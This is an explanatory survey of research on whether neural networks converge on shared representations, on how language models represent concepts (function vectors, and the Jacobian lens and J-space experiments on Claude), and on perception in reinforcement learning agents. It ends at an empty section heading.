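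The word "intrinsic" therefore applies most fully to vectors together with the computation that uses them. Together they determine how "dog" affects the score for "sleeps", but whether such relations could make a vector be about dogs is a separate question.

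## Do separately trained models arrive at the same structure?

If networks with different designs and different data arrive at the same relations among their vectors, an accident of one training run can't explain those relations. They more probably come from something the networks share, such as overlapping data, similar tasks or the world that the data describe.

Researchers give an image model a set of pictures and a language model their captions, then compare how the two models arrange their vectors. They use this method because the theorem about equal predictions doesn't apply to models with no inputs or outputs in common.

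### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their training objective or type of data. On this view, images and text record the same world. A network that models either well has to capture some of the structure of the events behind it, so networks should become more alike as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world outside only by its shadows.

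Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models with various designs, objectives and training data. The models that did best on a standard collection of visual tasks arranged photographs in similar ways, while the weaker models differed more from one another. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image models' arrangement of the pictures. Agreement was highest for CLIP, an image model that learns by matching pictures to captions, and fell after further training on image classification.

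"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Every additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a model that can do many tasks has fewer options. A larger model can represent more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple ways of fitting their data, which narrows the options further. The paper acknowledges that differences between senses may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

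### Neighbours and whole arrangements

The evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Suppose that two models represent each of six pictures by a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours, which is the share of each item's k closest items that the two models have in common. With k = 1, the overlap here is 1, because both models pair the cat with the dog, the car with the truck and the apple with the pear.

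Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every item's vector and then takes the dot product of every pair of items, which gives a table of similarities K. CKA measures how nearly proportional the two tables are:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᴬᵢⱼKᴮᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ(Kᴬᵢⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ(Kᴮᵢⱼ)²)

With one number per item, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows. Both rows average 5.5. After subtracting 5.5 from each entry, the products of matching entries add up to 51.5 and the squares in each row add up to 101.5, so CKA is (51.5/101.5)² = 0.26. The score is low because model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, whereas model B puts the animals in the middle.

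Rotating a model's vectors or enlarging them all equally changes neither measure, but stretching them in one direction can change both. A network's later layers can often undo such stretching, so a low score doesn't prove that two models work differently.

### Correcting for chance

Huh and colleagues mainly measured how much each input's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between models. Other researchers also reported convergence in global measures such as CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on such measures by chance alone.

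Unrelated models can score as more similar when they have longer vectors or more layers. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of entries per vector, because longer vectors offer more ways for the items to line up by accident. Vector length doesn't affect the chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap. Two unrelated models should share about k/(n − 1) of each item's k nearest neighbours, where n is the number of items, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 items and k = 10. The number of layers matters for both measures because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

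To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and again recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and took as a threshold c the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If s is the score with the right captions, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − c)/(1 − c))

which is 0 for anything up to the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.

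They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size within model families. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement, so the models seemed to match in which items were neighbours but not in how close those items were.

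Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. This narrows the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

### How fine the agreement is

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may include any other vehicles in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared models using far larger sets. In a large set, the nearest neighbour in an image model might be another car seen from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. The two models would then disagree even though both neighbours are reasonable.

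With k = 10, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the models disagreed on more than 99% of neighbours. Large sets don't make agreement impossible, since pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. The overlap between image and language models was also stable when k was kept at 1% of the set as the set grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1% of the set, so the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration was about broad categories.

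The disagreement might arise because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose as captions got longer but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models.

They also checked whether newer language models continued the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. The trend partly continued when the models were judged by their ability to predict text, but not when they were judged by tests of reasoning and knowledge, where agreement with the image model levelled off. The comparison used only one family of image models, so agreement might still rise further with better image models.

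### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted a local measure, neighbour overlap, with a global one, CKA. These also differ in that neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example, model A's tree links cat to dog, dog to car, car to truck, truck to apple and apple to pear. Model B's tree has three of these five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

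After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. This suggested that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods after all, if one compares relations.

You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the models disagreed about its length. The weight was exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are the two lengths after rescaling and τ sets the tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a link 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39 instead of 1, and the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. With τ = 0.01, they kept about 6%. A stricter test must lower the scores, but the scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter. This suggests that relations between items converge more than distances do.

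### Global convergence reopened

A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned both the local reading and the reply to it. They argue that the studies disagree partly because their measures demand different amounts of agreement. Two models that agree on every distance also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on neighbours and spanning trees, but the reverse does not hold. They arrange such criteria by strength and call the resulting account the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. (Xiong has used the same name for an unrelated hypothesis.)

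They mainly object to Gröger and colleagues' calibration. The threshold comes from the highest chance score over all pairs of layers, so it can grow faster than the real score as models get larger. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 against a threshold of 0.3, and a large one scores 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the large model appears to agree less.

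Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models, before and after calibrating the highest score.

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The loss of global convergence may therefore result from choosing the highest score, so whether models converge globally is again an open question.

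This does not establish that global convergence happens. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, and the trend in LLaMA-1 also reversed when the score for each pair of layers was calibrated before the highest was chosen, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. Even the better-supported trend in neighbour overlap can depend on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

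The spanning trees are weak evidence of global agreement because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, provided that no two distances are equal. In the example, the three links that both trees share are exactly the three pairs of nearest neighbours. Among real models, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. In nearly all cases, the models still shared more of the remaining links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grew with size.

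They also attribute at least part of the collapse in agreement in the larger sets to scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance when there are more items. That fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement is stable when the number of neighbours is 1% of the set. It doesn't undermine their main conclusion, because models of the same kind agreed with each other on fine detail much more than image models agreed with language models.

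### What untrained networks share

Shuffling captions tests whether two models agree more than unrelated models would, but it can't show whether the agreement was learned, because two untrained networks might also treat similar pictures similarly. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks as a control in their study of 162 image models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

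They showed each model 22,248 pictures of objects from 1,854 categories and calculated how similarly it represented each pair of pictures. They then broke down each model's similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score of zero or more. The highest-scoring pictures on one dimension might all be animals, for example, and those on another might all be red. To test whether a dimension recurred in other models, they matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, took the squared cosine between the matched lists of scores, and corrected it for chance by shuffling the pictures. A dimension's universality is the average of these corrected values over the other models, where 1 would mean that all of them have it.

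The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on the same model typically gave 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models. People who looked at the top images for the least universal dimensions found no common property in 78% of cases. For the most universal dimensions, they found none in 4% of cases, and in 80% the images shared a type of object or an idea, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

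Mahner and colleagues then replaced the trained models with random numbers, with the main patterns in the raw pixels, and with untrained versions of 79 designs:

| Comparison | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random numbers with trained models | 0.030 |

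The untrained networks agreed with one another about as much as the trained ones did, so agreement between models is not by itself evidence of learning, even after a correction for chance. But the untrained networks agreed with the trained ones only slightly more than random numbers did. Training evidently replaced the initial structure rather than just strengthening it, and the trained models largely shared the new structure too.

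The two structures also differed in their relation to brains. Among trained models, those with more universal dimensions more accurately predicted activity in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The correlation between universality and accuracy was 0.74 for trained models and 0.06 for untrained networks. The difference was less clear for people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out, because untrained networks with more universal dimensions also predicted these better. Overall, untrained networks predicted the judgements correctly 35.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for trained models and 33.3% for guessing.

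### Data, design and training

Untrained networks have learned nothing, so their agreement must come from the images and how the architectures process them. The trained models can't simply have passed on the strongest patterns in their input, because the patterns in raw pixels did not match the learned dimensions.

Mahner and colleagues looked for the source of the learned structure by comparing models that differed in one respect. Among 64 models trained to classify the same photographs, the type of design had no statistically significant effect on universality, though one of the four types included only six models and another only three. The task mattered more. Among networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least universal. However, these networks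 all scored low, with averages of 0.05 to 0.12 across the groups of tasks.

The variety of the training data seemed to matter more than the amount. Models trained on about 1,000 image categories were as universal as models trained on about 21,000. But in a separate comparison of four models that differed only in their training images, the model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while the others scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

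A model's universality was not reliably related to its size or its accuracy at classifying photographs. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, since Huh and colleagues had found that better models agreed more. The studies measured both agreement and ability differently, so they don't contradict each other outright, but better models evidently don't agree more on every measure.

Models trained on the same data and task, with the same design, may still not arrive at the same structure. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it using only matrix multiplications. Such a network can stretch its code in many ways and still reconstruct the input equally well. Under ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the limits set in advance. More data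 did not help because the training method did not favour any one arrangement of the code. With a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. Larger image networks depended less on the penalty. In one experiment with 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without it.

The objective can also affect distances without affecting relations. In a small mathematical model, Shi and colleagues compared two methods that learn by pulling the vectors of related items together. Given about 17 billion examples, the two methods ranked the distances between test items identically in 94 of 96 cases, though the distances themselves still differed. When Shi and colleagues looked for such a distortion between real image and language models, it accounted for almost none of the disagreement. Those models therefore differ in more than how they scale their distances, and the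 distortion is unlikely to explain why You and colleagues found more agreement on relations than on distances.

The shared structure could come from the world or from the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging on. The broad categories that image and language models share could reflect real divisions between animals, vehicles and fruit, or the choices of the people who took the pictures and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues consider this broad agreement unsurprising because the models' training data from the internet overlap. Most of Mahner and colleagues' models also learned from pictures that people had chosen and often labeled. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models trained on data that people had neither selected nor described. Even then, a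 shared structure might not establish what any of the vectors are about.

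## How much of a trained language model's processing runs through concepts?

A trained language model can have stable representations of concepts such as animals, vehicles and fruit without using them for every input. To measure how much of the model's processing runs through concepts, researchers have to find a concept inside the model, change its representation, and see which outputs change.

### Concepts as directions

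Much of this research assumes that a model represents a property, such as being able to fly, as a direction in its activation space. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses a definition from earlier work by Park and colleagues. A vector d represents a property if adding any positive multiple of d to an activation makes the model more likely to express that property, without affecting properties that can vary independently of it. Something with the vector v then has the property if

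v · d ≥ τ

for some threshold τ. This cuts the space in two, with everything that has the property on one side.

Xiong builds concepts by combining such cuts. Suppose the first entry of a vector measures flying and the second measures hunting, both with a threshold of 0.5. If eagle is (0.9, 0.8), dove is (0.8, 0.1) and wolf is (0.1, 0.9), only the eagle passes both thresholds, so "bird of prey" could be the region where both conditions hold. Adding a condition never enlarges the region, so the concepts form a hierarchy. This hierarchy is a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a most general concept that falls under both and a most specific concept that covers both.

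Xiong looked for this structure in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o listed relevant properties and labelled which things had them, and Xiong fitted a direction to each property. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 78–83% for animals, plants and food and 70–75% for events and cognition, compared with 45–50% for a random baseline. The directions also helped predict which categories contain which others, though less accurately.

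The evidence that models combine concepts logically is weaker. The overlap of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but Xiong's method returned "horse", "pony" and "stallion". For "dog" and "wolf" it returned "hound" and "puppy". These words resemble the inputs without belonging to both categories. Xiong also read the properties from the vectors without altering them, so the results show that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it.

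### The vectors that drive a task

Causal evidence comes from prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* showed that a vector extracted from such prompts, called a function vector, can make a model perform the same task in other settings. Researchers often assumed that this vector was the model's concept of the task, in this case opposites. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether the vector stays the same when only the format of the prompt changes.

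They used seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They then ranked the attention heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways.

One ranking scored attention heads by their causal effect. Researchers scrambled the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", so that the prompt no longer showed a pattern. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much more likely "dirty" became. The function vector was the sum of the most effective heads' outputs.

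The other ranking measured how consistent each head was. The researchers compared a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether they were more alike when the prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They then added up the outputs of the most consistent heads to get what they call a concept vector.

In every model, the top 20 heads in the two rankings had at most four in common. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90. The type of question mattered more than the language. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had found that function vectors from open questions grouped by relation in both languages, while those from multiple-choice questions all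 clustered together. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the question format.

The difference affected the model's output. Opiełka and colleagues gave the larger Llama model a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations and ended in "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. They then added vectors for "opposite" taken from each format. The table shows the largest resulting increase in probability.

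| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word for sweet, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Across all tasks, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched but more consistent effects when they did not. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models have abstract representations of relations, but that other representations drive their performance on these prompts. Adding concept vectors does change the answer, though, and replacing the output of one head at a time could miss a concept that many heads carry together. Still, a model can evidently do a task involving opposites mainly through vectors that mix the relation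 with the question's format.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from words instead of relations. They looked for activations that make a model inclined to say something, whether or not it is about to say it, and then tested what else those activations do. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

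Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change inside the network affects the words that come out later. It has three steps:

1. Take the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t. A slight change to it alters the final layer's vectors at t and at every later position t′. For small changes the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
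2. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts:

 J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

3. Multiply an activation by J and apply the model's usual normalisation, readout matrix W and softmax:

 lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores go to the tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

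Averaging across contexts removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose moving along one direction changes the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, while moving along another changes it by 6, −6 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction counts as a general disposition to output "spider".

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens mostly produces noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mostly gives the next token in the last few.

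Each row of WJ is a direction associated with one token, called the token's J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so almost any activation could be written as a weighted sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

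For example, suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and only one can be used at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The point in the J-space nearest to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). This J-space component accounts for nine-tenths of the activation's squared length. In Claude, the J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in activations.

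### Swapping unspoken words

A list of plausible words doesn't prove that the model uses them, especially since interpretability tools can find apparently meaningful features even in random networks. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped one word's representation for another's. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors for the two words, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which recovers how much of each vector an activation contains. The swap is

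c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the lens ranked "soccer" highly just before the answer. After they swapped "soccer" for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". This result partly follows from how the lens works, because it selects directions that affect words. So they also built a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording Claude's activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of such a vector's variance.

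Gurnee and colleagues then swapped either the J-space components or the remainders of these vectors, after scaling the changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space components brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves. The 5% fell to zero when they also kept the relevant part of the J-space at its original values, so the small effect of the remainders had passed through the J-space too.

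The same components matter for reasoning. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the J-space component of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept's representation did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the J-space component was held fixed. In a related experiment, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model worked out the animal before the number of legs.

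A model can also use one representation to answer several questions. The same kind of swap, from "France" to "China", changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of the 48 for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

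### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next gave Claude several tasks that depended on the same information. In one experiment, they showed it eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" and compared the answers.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
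| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The results were nearly the same for all eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it. However, Gurnee and colleagues changed only the activations at the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the passage's unchanged activations and use them to continue in Spanish.

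The experiment on line length avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. Claude read a passage with line breaks at a regular width and either continued it or answered a question about the length of a line. To continue correctly, it had to track the number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. Claude then gave the length of a line as 65 instead of 46, and the first letter of that number as S instead of F. But when it continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before.

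The pattern held across eleven passages. Number words almost never appeared in the lens's output while Claude continued the text, but they did when a question called for them. Claude was therefore using the line's length in both cases, though only its answers depended on the representation the lens could find.

The tense of a sentence gave a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe to detect the past tense and removed the probe's J-space component. A sentence in the past tense raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the lens's ranking but hardly changed the probe's reading.

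A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. It measured the effect on fourteen tasks, counting maths problems with and without written working as separate tasks.

| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exams (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammaticality (CoLA) |
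| Score fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia (TriviaQA), multi-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller loss with written working than without | Maths problems (GSM8K) |

Writing out the steps presumably helps because the model can read an intermediate result from its own text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The drop in trivia scores doesn't fit this claim well. The exams also test facts, but they supply the possible answers, so the J-space may matter more for producing a fact than for recognising one.

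The summary also overstates this test by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. The experiment removed ten J-lens vectors, but about 25 are typically active at once. A task that survived might still have used some of the remaining vectors.

### Whether the rest is nonconceptual

The 6–7% figure is a share of the variance in vectors that all stood for concepts, such as sports and countries, so it doesn't mean that only 6–7% of Claude's processing is conceptual. Variance measures how large a component is, not how much of the network's computation depends on it. The rest of the vector for "rugby" is still part of a representation of rugby, even if the model can't report it directly.

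The lens also misses concepts whose names are longer than one token. It breaks "photosynthesis" into pieces, and a reader has to guess from "phot" what the model is representing. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens for about 12,700 common words, many of them longer than one token. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the ends of passages that the word would naturally continue, then adjusted the average to isolate what distinguished that word from others. Using this lens, they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven as the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the nationality it gave changed from Russian to German. The original lens has no vector for either name.

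A further extension finds whole phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, combinations of ten phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in activations after whitening. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model and measure differ, but it suggests that what a model can put into words depends partly on the lens's vocabulary.

Even a perfect vocabulary would leave out how the concepts relate to each other. For example, a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may combine its concepts in ways that the lens can't detect. They also don't know whether the early layers lack reportable content or hold it in a form that the lens can't read.

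Being unable to put something into words is different from lacking a concept of it. Many psychologists credit infants with concepts before they can speak. Conversely, a researcher's ability to describe a feature doesn't make it a concept for the model. For example, one feature outside the J-space responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. That is easy to describe, but the feature may only help predict the next few characters.

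Two findings suggest that some conceptual processing takes place outside the J-space. Claude could still pick the odd one out from a list after the removal, a task that requires sorting the items into kinds. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of the embeddings for two countries. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the blend. By the middle layers, they were usually close to those for one country or the other, and this was also true of the part outside the J-space. One would expect such a sharp boundary if the model represents France and China as distinct things, but it doesn't prove that the model has a concept.

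The line-break experiment is the best evidence for processing that bypasses concepts, because it doesn't rely on variance. The length of the line affected the output, but swapping the number that Claude could report had no effect. Even so, the swap rules out only that number as the cause, and a concept of length in some other form could have controlled the line break.

### A workspace for concepts

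Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness. The theory holds that many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find many parallels with the brain in their commentary on the results, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They stress that routine information, such as the length of a line, stays out of the J-space until a task requires it. They also note that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it.

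The commentary came out of an exchange with Anthropic's team, which ran some of the tests that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. They had doubted that the J-space holds 25 concepts, since several words might describe a single idea. When Claude then read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence that content enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory requires, and the results with blended countries provided some.

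Another test compared naming a concept with avoiding it. Claude read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the earlier part of the workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when that was the task, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country. A model may therefore need an explicit representation of a concept to avoid giving it as an answer, even when it can give that answer without the representation.

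Dehaene and Naccache point out that activity in the J-space is "spiky", with a few words scoring far above the rest. They would expect this of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they see a possible link with their view that human thought depends on something like symbols. This observation is more relevant to concepts than the comparison with consciousness, because the theory separates conscious from unconscious processing, and unconscious processing can also be conceptual. An example is unconscious semantic priming, which both researchers studied in the 1990s, in which the meaning of a stimulus affects people who did not consciously see it.

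### Specific and general computation

A distinction from philosophy describes the difference between Claude's tasks without referring to consciousness. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) distinguishes computations that depend on what a representation is about from computations that follow the same principle whatever it is about. A network trained to label pictures learns to map some images to "train" and others to "cherry". It can't use what it learned about trains to label cherries, so its computation is content-specific. By contrast, some game-playing agents apply the same rule to every position. They store each position they meet and judge a new one by averaging the rewards that followed the most similar stored positions.

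Shea's distinction applies to the patterns of activation that represent things, not to single units, which follow general rules in every network. In Shea's view, human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them. For example, the concept of a dog gives access to specific expectations about barking, but it can also fill a place in an argument that would work equally well for cats.

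Claude's answers about countries seem to combine content-specific and general steps. The step from France to Paris is content-specific, because it doesn't help with the capital of China. The step that carries whichever country is in the J-space to whichever question is in the prompt is more general. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that seem to do some of this carrying. The heads copy J-lens vectors from one position to another while keeping different words distinct. When the experimenters switched off the best 1% of them, Claude reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

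The line break looks more like a content-specific habit, in which certain lengths lead to a new line. When a question requires the number, other operations can use it, such as one that finds its first letter. This fits Shea's view of concepts as a link between specialised skills and general reasoning.

Processing can be general without being conceptual. An attention head that copies whatever token followed a word the last time it appeared treats every token alike, and it needn't represent what any of them means. Claude's general operations also apply only to some contents, or at least the lens detects them only for some, as the failure with numbers shows.

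### The answer under each definition of a concept

If a concept is any learned feature, almost all of Claude's processing is conceptual, including how it handles line breaks and the page numbers in citations. A feature then counts as a concept even if it isn't reportable, so the lens is irrelevant.

The evidence is mixed under the middle definition, which requires a representation to work across contexts and tasks. Claude's representation of France qualifies because Claude uses it to answer several kinds of question. In the Llama and Qwen models, concept vectors for relations such as "opposite" come close, but the function vectors that drive performance are tied to a format. Whatever controlled the line break has not been shown to do anything else. Some processing therefore probably doesn't run through concepts in this sense, although no experiment has measured how much. The J-space can't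 be used to measure it, because the J-space leaves out some concepts and a concept can be present without affecting the task.

The strictest standard is Evans's generality constraint, which requires that a thinker who can combine some ideas can combine them all. Claude comes close for countries, since the swaps worked for most combinations of country and question. The swaps never worked for numbers, and the lens produces only a list of words, which can't show whether the model has joined them into a thought. Some theorists also expect a thinker to be able to use concepts without a current stimulus, and Claude has done something similar. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As Claude copied, the lens ranked "nine" highly and then, in later layers, "seven". The calculation was independent of the sentence, although the prompt included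 an instruction to do it.

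## Can a reinforcement learning agent act well without learned perception?

Everything Claude did in those experiments passed through trained parameters. Experimenters can run a more drastic test on agents that play video games by leaving an agent's perception untrained, or replacing it with something handmade, and measuring the agent's score.

### The agent's loop

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, describe the agent's loop in standard notation. At step t, the encoder computes zₜ = f(oₜ) from the observation oₜ, a policy π chooses an action based on zₜ, and the game returns a reward rₜ and the next observation. The observation usually consists of the last few frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

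Training aims to increase the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point scored two steps from now counts as 0.81 points. Many agents also compute a value estimate, which predicts the return. When an action leads to a higher return than predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations.

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent, and it doesn't specify what turns observations into actions. The agent can use a transformer, a small image network or no network at all.

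### Tables and handmade features

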